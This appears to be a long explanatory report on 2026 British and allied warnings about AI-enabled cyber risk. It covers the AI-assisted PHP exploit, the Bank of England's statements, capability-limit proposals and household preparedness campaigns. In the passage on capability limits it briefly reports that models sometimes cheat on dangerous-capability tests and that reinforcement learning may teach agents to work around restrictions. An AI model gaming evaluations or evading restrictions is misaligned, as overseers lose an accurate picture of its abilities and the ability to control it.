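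For the rest of the economy, official surveys mostly provide a baseline. In the government's 2025 survey, 27 per cent of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38 per cent in 2021. A later edition should show whether the June appeal to boards reversed that decline. No official survey yet shows whether firms patch faster or spend more than before June.

The usual figures on patching times and security budgets come from vendors, which have an interest in finding that customers do too little. Verizon, which sells security services, reported in 2025 that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in internet-facing devices such as firewalls, and that the median fix took 32 days. If attackers need eight days to exploit a flaw, as the German government estimates, a firm at that median speed would be open to attack for more than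 three weeks.

### The Bank of England's statements

Banks and payment systems count as critical national infrastructure in Britain, and the Bank of England has repeatedly discussed frontier AI since the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Joint statement with the FCA and the Treasury | Boards must understand the risk and fund repairs |
| 9 July | Bailey's letter to the Treasury Committee | Attackers still face limits, which may not last |
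| August | Bailey's letter to G20 finance officials | Attacks could become faster, cheaper and easier to repeat |
| 19 November | Draft guidance with the FCA | Firms must be able to detect, contain and recover from attacks |
| 26 November | *Financial Stability Report* | Cyber and operational risks are a more prominent threat |

In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote that frontier models were already more capable than a skilled practitioner, as well as faster and cheaper. They told firms to weigh the danger of unsupported systems when deciding what to invest in, and to consider insurance. They said none of these expectations were new. Their statement came five weeks before the Five Eyes statement and gave firms more detail, but it covered only one sector.

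Bailey was more careful in July, writing that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, that the models could be costly to use at scale, and that companies offered the strongest versions only to trusted partners. He nevertheless took the warning to G20 finance officials in August, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

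Cost was the first of these limits to weaken. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could beat AISI's hardest simulated network for $168 a run. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted growth in AI agents and open-weight models. Open-weight models weaken the limit on access. Bailey's point about simulations still holds, because nobody was defending AISI's network.

The Bank worries most about several firms failing together because they share a supplier. A single bank can prepare for its own outage but cannot test what happens if several others fail at once. In October an industry group rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider. Financial authorities planned a further exercise in December on how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The Bank will also add a frontier AI scenario to its 2027 stress test, which should provide better evidence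 than a survey because firms will have to show how they would restore services.

Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years. The increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. The discovery that month of serious flaws in software that runs much of the web may have contributed.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 that looked worrying, but its maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. They debated for two years how to fix the problem without breaking other people's add-ons, according to Tom's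 Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

When a PHP process runs out of memory, it jumps straight to its clean-up code. If it was partway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who can control that data with a carefully written web request may be able to run commands on the server.

In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help turn a flaw that experts had set aside as harmless into a working exploit. Tom's Hardware credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the discovery. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card said that a human had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. These accounts can both be true. The exploit gives firms a reason to look again at old bugs that they decided not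 to fix.

The maintainers and several companies secretly prepared a patch for release on 21 October. The secret leaked two days early according to ITPro, or a few hours early according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, which reports that the company Chainguard allegedly published software containing the fix too soon. Someone had already found out by 17 October, when an Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to use the exploit from an address that hid the sender's identity.

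Suppliers then argued about who had behaved badly. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that an early fix helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames an independent researcher who published a working demonstration before the patch. Both companies sell protection for websites and were partly criticising competitors. Their case for waiting is strong as long as attackers don't know about the flaw. Once somebody was trying the exploit, each extra day of secrecy also left website owners undefended, although few people could have known that at the time.

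Attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers within hours of the patch coming out, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the release. The NCSC advised organisations that could not patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, and Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website carrying its own guidance.

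The response also showed why firms cannot simply patch faster when asked. Customers who shared a server had to wait for their hosting company to patch it. About 73 per cent of PHP installations used versions that no longer received official fixes, and upgrading can break a site whose code depends on the old version. Firms that did patch had trouble confirming it because their servers displayed unreliable version numbers.

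About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Most of the break-ins involved Palo Alto firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet, a mistake that the first Five Eyes action would correct. Other targets had some luck because modern servers store code at random places in memory, which made it hard for attackers to find what they needed, and because many of the published exploits, some of them written by AI, were unreliable.

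Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The cost-loss rule gives different answers for different sites. If closing for a day costs a shop £5,000 and a break-in would cost it £500,000, closing is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 1 per cent. Akamai puts the number of exposed machines at two million to more than five million. Even if attackers had secretly broken into 2,000 of two million machines, the chance would have been 0.1 per cent, so the shop would have done better to stay open. A police force with the same daily closing cost but £50 million of harm at risk should have closed if the chance was above 0.01 per cent.

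That calculation relies on hindsight, because on 21 October nobody knew how badly the exploits would work. Some sites also avoided break-ins because their owners had closed or patched the sites. But the small number of break-ins also shows why a severity score shouldn't be read as a forecast of how many attackers will succeed. The flaws' score of 9.2 out of 10 measures how much damage an exploit could do under certain conditions.

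### What AI developers are asked to do

Security agencies want developers to submit models for independent testing before release, report incidents quickly and give defenders more help. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Bailey wants countries, especially China, to cooperate on testing models before and after release. Testing after release matters because users find new ways to use a model and developers change its safeguards.

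Developers have taken some action on each request, mostly at their own discretion. They chose which models to give AISI, when to report their agents' misbehaviour, and what to tell the US government about weaknesses in encryption. Several later publicly backed the government's call to upgrade encryption.

AI developers have given defenders substantial help, but it has sometimes been difficult for software maintainers to handle. By 22 May Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, which people still had to check. Volunteers often maintain this software. If a tenth of the candidates were real, maintainers would have about 2,300 flaws to fix, and the PHP Foundation struggled with one problem for two years. AI developers would help more if they also supplied tested patches or paid for maintainers' time.

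The companies' other main measure is to offer their strongest models only to trusted partners, which gives those partners time to find flaws before attackers get similar tools. Bailey called some restriction an important part of managing the risk. But the head start is short because open-weight models reach similar ability within months. Bailey also noted that the safeguards on widely available models are not always reliable.

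Restricting access to advanced models also leaves some defenders with weaker tools than others. In July the Bank set up a forum where financial institutions with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators and the NCSC. A small insurer outside that group has to find the same flaws with weaker tools. Sharing results would reduce the gap without giving everyone the model.

### The Dumfries House Principles

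On 4 December King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of a September meeting with technology leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft them, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on transatlantic relations, ran confidential talks between the September meeting and the launch.

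Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none of the companies formally signed the text, though people have described them as signatories. Royal sources described the companies' help with drafting and attendance at the reception as voluntary support. The text has no enforcement mechanism or reporting requirement. Ditchley said the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

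Some of the principles are broad enough for almost anyone to accept, such as the one that calls AI an essential engine of human progress. Others could embarrass a company that ignored them. The document says that decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty must really be made by humans, not just approved by them as a formality. It also says that red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, and that anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable.

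The principles do little of what the agencies want. Companies did not promise to test systems before release or to report incidents by a deadline, and they cannot make an international agreement themselves. In Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the principles for looking beyond regulation to questions about values. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but listed what engineers would still have to settle, including who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and who can step in when it goes wrong. His list is closer than the principles to what MI6's chief asked for.

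### A proposal for limits on AI capability

Four days earlier, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had made a more specific offer, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

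Such limits need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better prediction lowers perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number, improves steadily as companies train larger models, and does not depend on choosing a set of exam questions.

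Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at, say, breaking into a network without making it better at predicting text.

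Kaplan's objection is serious because reinforcement learning may also teach agents to work around restrictions. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that worries safety researchers. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as AISI's cyber tasks, would be a better basis for a limit, though they are already becoming too easy for models, which sometimes cheat on them. The two companies have started to exchange numbers, although the principles do not require it.

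### Do developers profit from alarm?

A developer's warnings can advertise its model's power, help it sell defensive tools to frightened firms, attract customers for exclusive access, and win support for safety rules that a smaller competitor could not afford to follow. Even if every warning is true, the public can get a distorted view of the risks, because a company will find it easier to publicise the warnings that help its business.

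Outsiders such as AISI have checked some of the claims, and the PHP flaws were real whichever company's model helped find them. Alarm has also hurt developers commercially. In June, the American government took two of Anthropic's models off the market. A limit on capability would restrict the leading companies first and give their rivals time to catch up, although the leaders might gain if no one else could afford to demonstrate the required safeguards.

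Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, gave the BBC a different response, Infobae reported. He said companies warn that their own products pose existential risks while governments offer them tax breaks and data centres. He thinks it is time the authorities listened. An admission against one's own interest deserves attention, but the companies have so far kept most of that government support despite their warnings.

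There is also some evidence that the industry as a whole does not exaggerate cyber risk. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services* describes a 2026 survey in which 32 per cent of AI vendors prioritised cyber and operational resilience, compared with 46 per cent of financial firms and 59 per cent of regulators. Most of those vendors do not build frontier models, so the result is only weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

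The criticism is strongest when developers present their products as the remedy. Firms that had tried frontier models told the FCA that the benefit depended less on the model than on their own staff, tools and procedures. A company can accept a developer's evidence that attacks are getting easier and still spend its money on engineers rather than on the developer's products.

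## What households are asked to do and how citizens have responded

Most of the year's warnings about AI gave households little or nothing to do. In Britain, the main official request to households comes from a campaign about all kinds of emergencies.

### The Be Ready campaign

The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government's work, launched the Be Ready campaign on 22 October 2026. It wants households to be able to manage for three days without power, water, phones or the internet. Its launch announcement, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), uses storms and wildfires as examples and does not mention AI. The campaign will run for three years, and much of its advice dates from 2024. The Cabinet Office describes the campaign as UK-wide, but IBTimes Australia's *Britain Tells Households to Stockpile Three Days of Supplies*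 reports that it is aimed at England and Wales.

The checklist recommends three litres of drinking water per person per day, more water for cooking and washing, and food that needs no cooking or refrigeration, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Bottled Water Sales Rose 67% After 'Be Ready' Campaign Launch* (2026). For three days, a family of four needs 36 litres of drinking water, which weighs 36 kilograms and takes up much of a cupboard. Adnkronos' Italian report *Fate scorte per emergenza di acqua, cibo e contanti* lists the other supplies, which include prescription medicines, a torch, a charged power bank, a battery or wind-up radio, banknotes and coins, and a paper list of phone numbers.

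Some steps cost nothing. People who would need extra help in a power cut can join the Priority Services Register so that energy and water companies know who they are. Officials also want people to know where to turn off their water, gas and electricity.

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that people who can prepare should do so, because emergency services could then prioritize those who need more help.

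On the day the campaign began, Defence Secretary Wes Streeting linked it to cyberattacks. He asked how people would cope if the payment systems at their local supermarket failed (Clarke and Paul, *Streeting urges households to stockpile for crisis*). That week, 32 government services were offline because of the PHP flaws, which researchers had found with the help of AI. But the tinned food and torches in a household stockpile would be just as useful after a storm.

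### Cash and a second bank account

The government's list includes cash, but advice on how much to keep comes mostly from elsewhere. Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση*, a Greek report, gives a rough range of £50 to £200 for a British household. It also quotes Molly Monks, a financial specialist at Parker Walsh, and gives her figures for a week's essentials as €60 per adult and €30 per child. A family of two adults and two children would have €180, or a little over €6 per person per day, which would buy basic food but not much fuel.

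People have to withdraw the money before an outage, because once it began they would compete for whatever was left in the cash machines. If each of Britain's roughly 28 million households gradually put aside £100, they would hold about £2.8 billion, a small share of the more than £80 billion in Bank of England notes already in circulation.

The advice to hold a second bank account is less official than many headlines implied. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told BBC radio on 2 December that he had two accounts and that others "might consider doing that as well". Downing Street later called this his personal view, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026). Nikhil Rathi, head of the FCA, had raised the idea in October, asking people whether they could manage if their "single provider goes down" (ITPro, *Open second bank account to protect against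 cyber attacks, AI minister says*).

A second account helps only if it still works when the first bank is down. Suppose each bank has a 1 in 500 chance of being down on a given day. Both will be down on about one day in 250,000 if their faults are unrelated, but on one day in 500 if they run on the same computers. Two brands can belong to the same group, as Lloyds and Halifax do. LHV Bank advises customers to check whether two brands share a banking licence, to use different card networks, and to keep some money in the spare account.

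Kroo Bank, which has a commercial interest in the subject, found that 47 per cent of British adults already have a second account. But in 2025 the FCA's *More people have bank accounts* reported that one in ten people had no cash savings to put in one, and another 21 per cent had less than £1,000.

### Advice in other countries

Skinner compared American advice with Europe's, and IBTimes Australia set out the position there.

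| Place | How long supplies should last | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 days | 3 litres of drinking water per person per day |
| European Union | At least 72 hours | A common minimum that member states can exceed |
| Sweden | At least a week | The state posts a printed guide to every household |
| United States | At least 3 days | One gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day, including for washing |
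| Canada | At least 72 hours | The federal kit list includes cash in small notes |
| Australia | 3 days to 2 weeks | No national standard; New South Wales suggests planning for 14 days at home |

Emergency planners chose three days because repair crews often need about that long to clear roads, fix substations and restore communications, according to El Balad's *ثلاثة أيام في الظلام*, an Arabic version of an Agence France-Presse story. Germany advises aiming for ten days where possible. The disaster researcher James Kendra told Skinner that three days was not enough. A larger stockpile protects people better in a severe emergency, but fewer households can afford one or have room for it.

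Australian advice is mostly about fires, floods and other natural hazards, but little of it would need to change for a cyberattack, apart from more emphasis on cash. The Tasmania State Emergency Service's *Prepare an emergency kit* already lists money along with a torch and radio. Finnish officials warn that a long power cut could stop both card terminals and cash machines, and recommend keeping enough cash for several days of essential purchases, according to El Cronista's Spanish-language report *Apagón masivo*.

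### What people bought

The research firm Worldpanel by Numerator compared sales in the ten days after the launch with the same period in 2025. Hand sanitiser sales rose by 83 per cent. Bottled water sales rose by 67 per cent, from £13.6 million to £22.8 million, and tinned and jarred food sales by 37 per cent, from £58.2 million to £79.5 million, according to London Business News' *Sales of bottled water and tinned food soar after government emergency warning*.

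These are large percentages of small amounts. The extra £9.2 million spent on water is about 33p per household. At 30p a litre, the £9.2 million would buy three days of drinking water for 3.4 million people, or about 5 per cent of the population.

LBC's *Grocery inflation edges up as sales of essentials jump* quoted Fraser McKevitt of Worldpanel as saying that the jump "wasn't panic buying". He said fewer than a third of households bought bottled water in October, but that means little without the usual share for comparison. His figures for tinned meat are better evidence, because the typical purchase stayed at around 500 grams even though about 400,000 more people bought it each day, a rise of 43 per cent.

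The electronics retailer Maplin also reported a 284 per cent rise in torch sales. The sales figures cannot prove that the campaign caused the increase, because the whole country heard about it at once, leaving no comparison group. News of the PHP flaws that week may also have contributed, but people worried only about hackers had little reason to buy hand sanitiser, which was on the government's list. The campaign is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the rise, although its publicity included Streeting's remarks about cyberattacks.

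The figures also do not show who bought the supplies. Some of the water may have gone to people who already had plenty, and some of the tins may have been eaten the following week. Official figures show that sales at food stores rose by 0.8 per cent in October, the strongest month in six, and supermarkets told the Office for National Statistics that Be Ready had contributed, according to LBC's *Government campaign drives shoppers to supermarkets to buy tins and UHT milk*. The campaign covered only the last ten days of that month.

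A Barclays survey published on 5 November found that 44 per cent of British adults had enough food and water for three days, London Business News' *What if the taps ran dry?* reported. Another 22 per cent had the food but not the water. The headline figure of 27 per cent stockpiling food and drink included people who were only considering it. Counted the same way, the figure was 36 per cent of shoppers in February 2019, when Britain might have left the European Union without a trade deal. The two surveys may have used different questions, but the comparison gives no sign of unusual alarm in 2026.

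In Canada, Wright (2026) reported in *Cash, power supplies and printed documents* that Google searches for "emergency preparedness" and "emergency essentials" spiked in November, but she gave no figures. Searches don't show that people prepared, and several people she met in downtown Toronto said they were not ready for a major digital outage.

### Why some people prepare and others do not

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975. In this theory, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They then judge whether they know a step that works, whether they can carry it out, and how much money, time or effort it will take. Someone who is frightened but sees no useful step may try to stop thinking about the danger instead of reducing it.

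Experiments support much of this. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Messages designed to frighten had a modest average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, about 0.29 of a standard deviation. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective. The paper found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. Most of the studies concerned health, though, where the steps are often simpler than preparing for a cyberattack.

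Surveys on household emergencies have had similar results. Van Valkengoed and Steg (2019) combined 106 studies from 23 countries in *Meta-analyses of factors motivating climate change adaptation behaviour*. The factors most closely related to preparing included believing that a measure works, believing that one can carry it out, and seeing others do it. Knowledge of the hazard was a much weaker predictor. Most of this evidence is correlational, and buying a torch may itself make people more confident that torches help.

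Randomised trials are rarer. In *Improving Latino Disaster Preparedness Using Social Networks* (2009), Eisenman and colleagues assigned low-income Latino residents of Los Angeles to either a small discussion group or a set of posted materials. Three months later, 187 of the 231 participants completed a follow-up survey. Among those who had started without emergency water, 93 per cent of the discussion group had stored some, compared with 67 per cent of those sent materials. The gap was similar for food. The trial had no untreated group, so it could not measure the effect of the posted materials alone, and participants may have exaggerated their preparations.

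Sweden sent the brochure *If Crisis or War Comes* to about 4.8 million households in 2018 and more than five million copies of a new version in late 2024. Because the brochure went to every household, nobody can compare similar households with and without it. Any change in Swedish preparedness after 2018 could also come from the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. Ireland, which posted booklets to 2.2 million homes in the autumn of 2026, has the same problem. A government could measure its booklet's effect at almost no extra cost by sending it to randomly chosen districts a few months before the rest.

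Believing in a threat is not enough to make people prepare. In an Australian Red Cross report from September, 83 per cent of people expected an emergency to affect them within five years, but the most common forms of preparation were thinking about the risks and considering a plan, at 36 per cent each.

Some households lack the money or space to stock up. The Turkish newspaper report *Zam geleceğini duyan soluğu markette aldı* (Sözcü, 2026) gives some results from a survey of British consumers that the trade magazine *The Grocer* ran in early November. Among people who knew of the government's advice but had not bought anything, 29 per cent said they could not afford to and 25 per cent said they had no storage space. At least 46 per cent gave neither reason, so offering free water would not have persuaded everyone.

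### Panic is rarer than officials fear

Officials have often held back warnings because they expected people to panic. Sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s, including Enrico Quarantelli, found that people in danger seldom flee blindly or trample others. For *Everyone for themselves?*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies and heard far more about cooperation than selfishness. People who had behaved badly may have been less likely to volunteer for an interview, but studies using other methods have found much the same.

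British supermarket shelves emptied in March 2020, and spending in the week of 16 to 22 March was 49 per cent higher than a year before. Using household purchase records from that period, O'Connell, de Paula and Smith found in *Preparing for a pandemic* (2021) that most of the increase came from more households than usual buying long-lasting goods, with only small increases in the amount bought per trip. Wealthier households increased their buying the most.

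Worldpanel found the same pattern in October 2026, which makes McKevitt's remark less reassuring, because shelves can empty even when nobody panics. A shop with three days' stock of tinned meat will run out in about two days if 43 per cent more customers each buy one tin. Retailers coped in October because the increase was moderate and suppliers could restock. Suppliers might not be able to do so in an actual emergency, which is why officials want people to build up supplies slowly in normal times.

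### What people think about AI risk and who they trust

Large polls taken before the 2026 warnings show that many people were already worried. Opinion may have changed since then.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 US adults | Worry that AI could be used to stir up political chaos | 77% worried |
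| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Pew, August 2024 | Same | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | Whether laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% said yes |

None of these questions covered whether people expected an AI-enabled cyberattack or would prepare for one. "Concerned" can also mean worried about jobs, schools or fake pictures, so the 50 per cent do not necessarily agree with the AI Security Institute about loss of control.

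Support for AI rules is broad. In the British survey, 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that risks serious harm. In Pew's 2024 poll, 58 per cent of Americans worried more that regulation would not go far enough, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. Supporting rules was easy in these polls because the pollsters did not ask people to accept slower medical research or more expensive services in exchange.

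Polls by campaign groups warrant more caution. The Future of Life Institute reported that 64 per cent of the 2,000 American adults it surveyed in autumn 2025 thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The wording probably raised the figure, because few people would choose to build something before it was safe.

Even neutral wording affects survey results. In a 25-country Pew survey in early 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent said they did not. That 47 per cent is well below the 62 per cent who had little or no confidence a few months earlier. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also measured slightly different things, because one asked about "trust" and the other about "confidence", with different answer options.

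Public trust in the UK government is low. In the OECD's 2023 survey, 27 per cent of people in the UK had high or moderately high trust in their national government, compared with an average of 39 per cent across member countries. Low trust does not always reduce preparation. *The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger and colleagues, 2013), a review of research on natural hazards, found that people who trust the authorities may prepare less because they expect the authorities to protect them. Trust matters more when people have to decide within minutes whether a message is genuine, as they did with several messages in November.

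### The November outages and the blackout rumour

Three large technical failures struck American companies and agencies within five days. Each had a different explanation.

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide. Britain's health service went back to paper records, Agence France-Presse reported. In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a software defect that had been in its network servers since July. When staff moved traffic from one part of the system to another, servers began to fail, and each failure put more load on the rest until over 80 per cent had stopped responding. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) describes the sequence and quotes Microsoft ruling out cyber activity and AI agents as causes.

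The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for about four hours. Its old telecommunications equipment had become unstable after receiving around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites investigators identified. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though his staff had not yet found the root cause.

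Chase was the only bank to confirm a fault on Monday 16 November, though many reports said four big banks had failed at the same time. Its fault was a software bug that slowed transactions. IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage* explains that news agencies had named the other banks based on complaints to Downdetector, a site that counts users' reports. Customers sending money from another bank to a Chase account could see a delay in their own bank's app and report that bank instead. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026) reports that United Airlines also fixed a technical problem that day and saw no sign of an attack.

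After months of official warnings about coming cyberattacks, people had reason to wonder whether one had caused the flight stoppage. "I know a lot of people are making that jump," Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said, as quoted in Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026). He denied an attack within hours, before anyone could have examined all the equipment, so his statement alone was weak evidence. The detailed technical accounts that followed are much stronger evidence because outside engineers and the companies' customers can compare them with what they saw. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) noted that a similar stoppage in 2023 had also raised fears of a cyberattack, and that the FAA later found contractors had deleted files by mistake.

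Meanwhile, a rumour spread that the world would lose power, internet and banking for 90 days from 17 November. The date came from a one-minute test of the American emergency alert system on radio and television. In one version, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test* (2026), hackers would break into everything online and the internet would close for three months "while an advanced AI system fixes vulnerabilities".

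The rumour began before the outages, which later gave believers more to cite as evidence. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation rejected it on 9 November, three days before Microsoft's failure, according to a Ukrainian report, TSN's *Банки "обнулять", а інтернет вимкнуть на три місяці*. The centre found that people were citing genuine government advice on stockpiling as proof that something was coming. Albeu's *How fears of a global blackout on November 17 took hold* reported that some people took the European Union's advice to keep 72 hours of supplies to mean that a planned blackout would last that long.

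Other people made up evidence, including a fake post in President Trump's name that told Americans to store 90 days of food and withdraw their cash. The post got millions of views. Its writer copied the tone of official campaigns, saying that this was "about being prepared, not panicking", according to Hindustan Times' *Fact check: Viral social media post falsely claims Trump urged Americans to stock up*. Some accounts that promote cryptocurrencies urged people to move their savings from banks into digital currency, which suggests a commercial motive.

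A similar panic would probably have arisen around another theme even without the official warnings. HuffPost's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Freaking Out About A Text Message* described people claiming before the 2023 alert test, well ahead of the AI warnings, that the signal would activate particles in vaccinated bodies. The suspicion already existed, and by 2026 the story had changed to one involving hackers, empty bank accounts and an AI.

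Hindustan Times' *JD Vance says ‘we don’t see a crisis coming down’* (2026) reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which ran the test, said on 16 November that there was "no secret emergency". The statement came a week after the Ukrainian centre's rebuttal and only a day before the supposed blackout. The test passed, and IBTimes UK's *November 17 Blackout Panic Goes Global* (2026) found no official mention of power cuts. The rumour makes the Canadian search figures harder to interpret, since some November searches may have come from people who had heard it.

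Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos thought it unfortunate that unrelated outages had coincided with prominent disclosures of flaws found by AI. Agencies can limit confusion by stating in household advice that it is not tied to a specific date or known plot. They could also agree in advance on who will explain an outage, and update the explanation as engineers learn more.

### The charge of scaremongering

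An audience member on the BBC's *Question Time* accused Streeting of scaremongering and said the advice would cause panic buying. He replied that the advice was about everyday threats such as wildfires, flooding and frozen pipes. At the launch, he had said that he wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed" and that other European countries were far ahead of Britain.

The shopping figures mostly support him. People bought a little more of what was on the list, but not in bulk. Research on fear also supports the campaign's design, because the campaign gives people cheap steps that help in many kinds of emergency. When the emergency in a warning doesn't happen, people can become slightly less responsive to later warnings, but households can still eat the tinned food they bought.

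Streeting's critics have a point about consistency. He spoke of hostile states and terrorists while opening a gun barrel factory, then of frozen pipes on television. An all-hazards campaign covers both, but people who heard only one version could reasonably feel misled by the other. The charge is harder to answer for warnings about loss of control over AI. When Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, he gave listeners something to fear but no step they could take at home. Citizens can respond to that danger mainly through politics, by voting and supporting rules on AI.

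Critics also complain that officials are passing their own work to the public. Neena Sharma of the security company Filigran told ITPro that, with trillions going into AI, the advice to citizens was to keep spare money in another account "or go back to cash". In October more than 180 academics, farmers and food campaigners backed a letter to the prime minister warning that nobody was responsible for feeding people if food supplies failed. Three days of tinned food would give the government time to respond to such a failure, but families would then need someone to deliver more.
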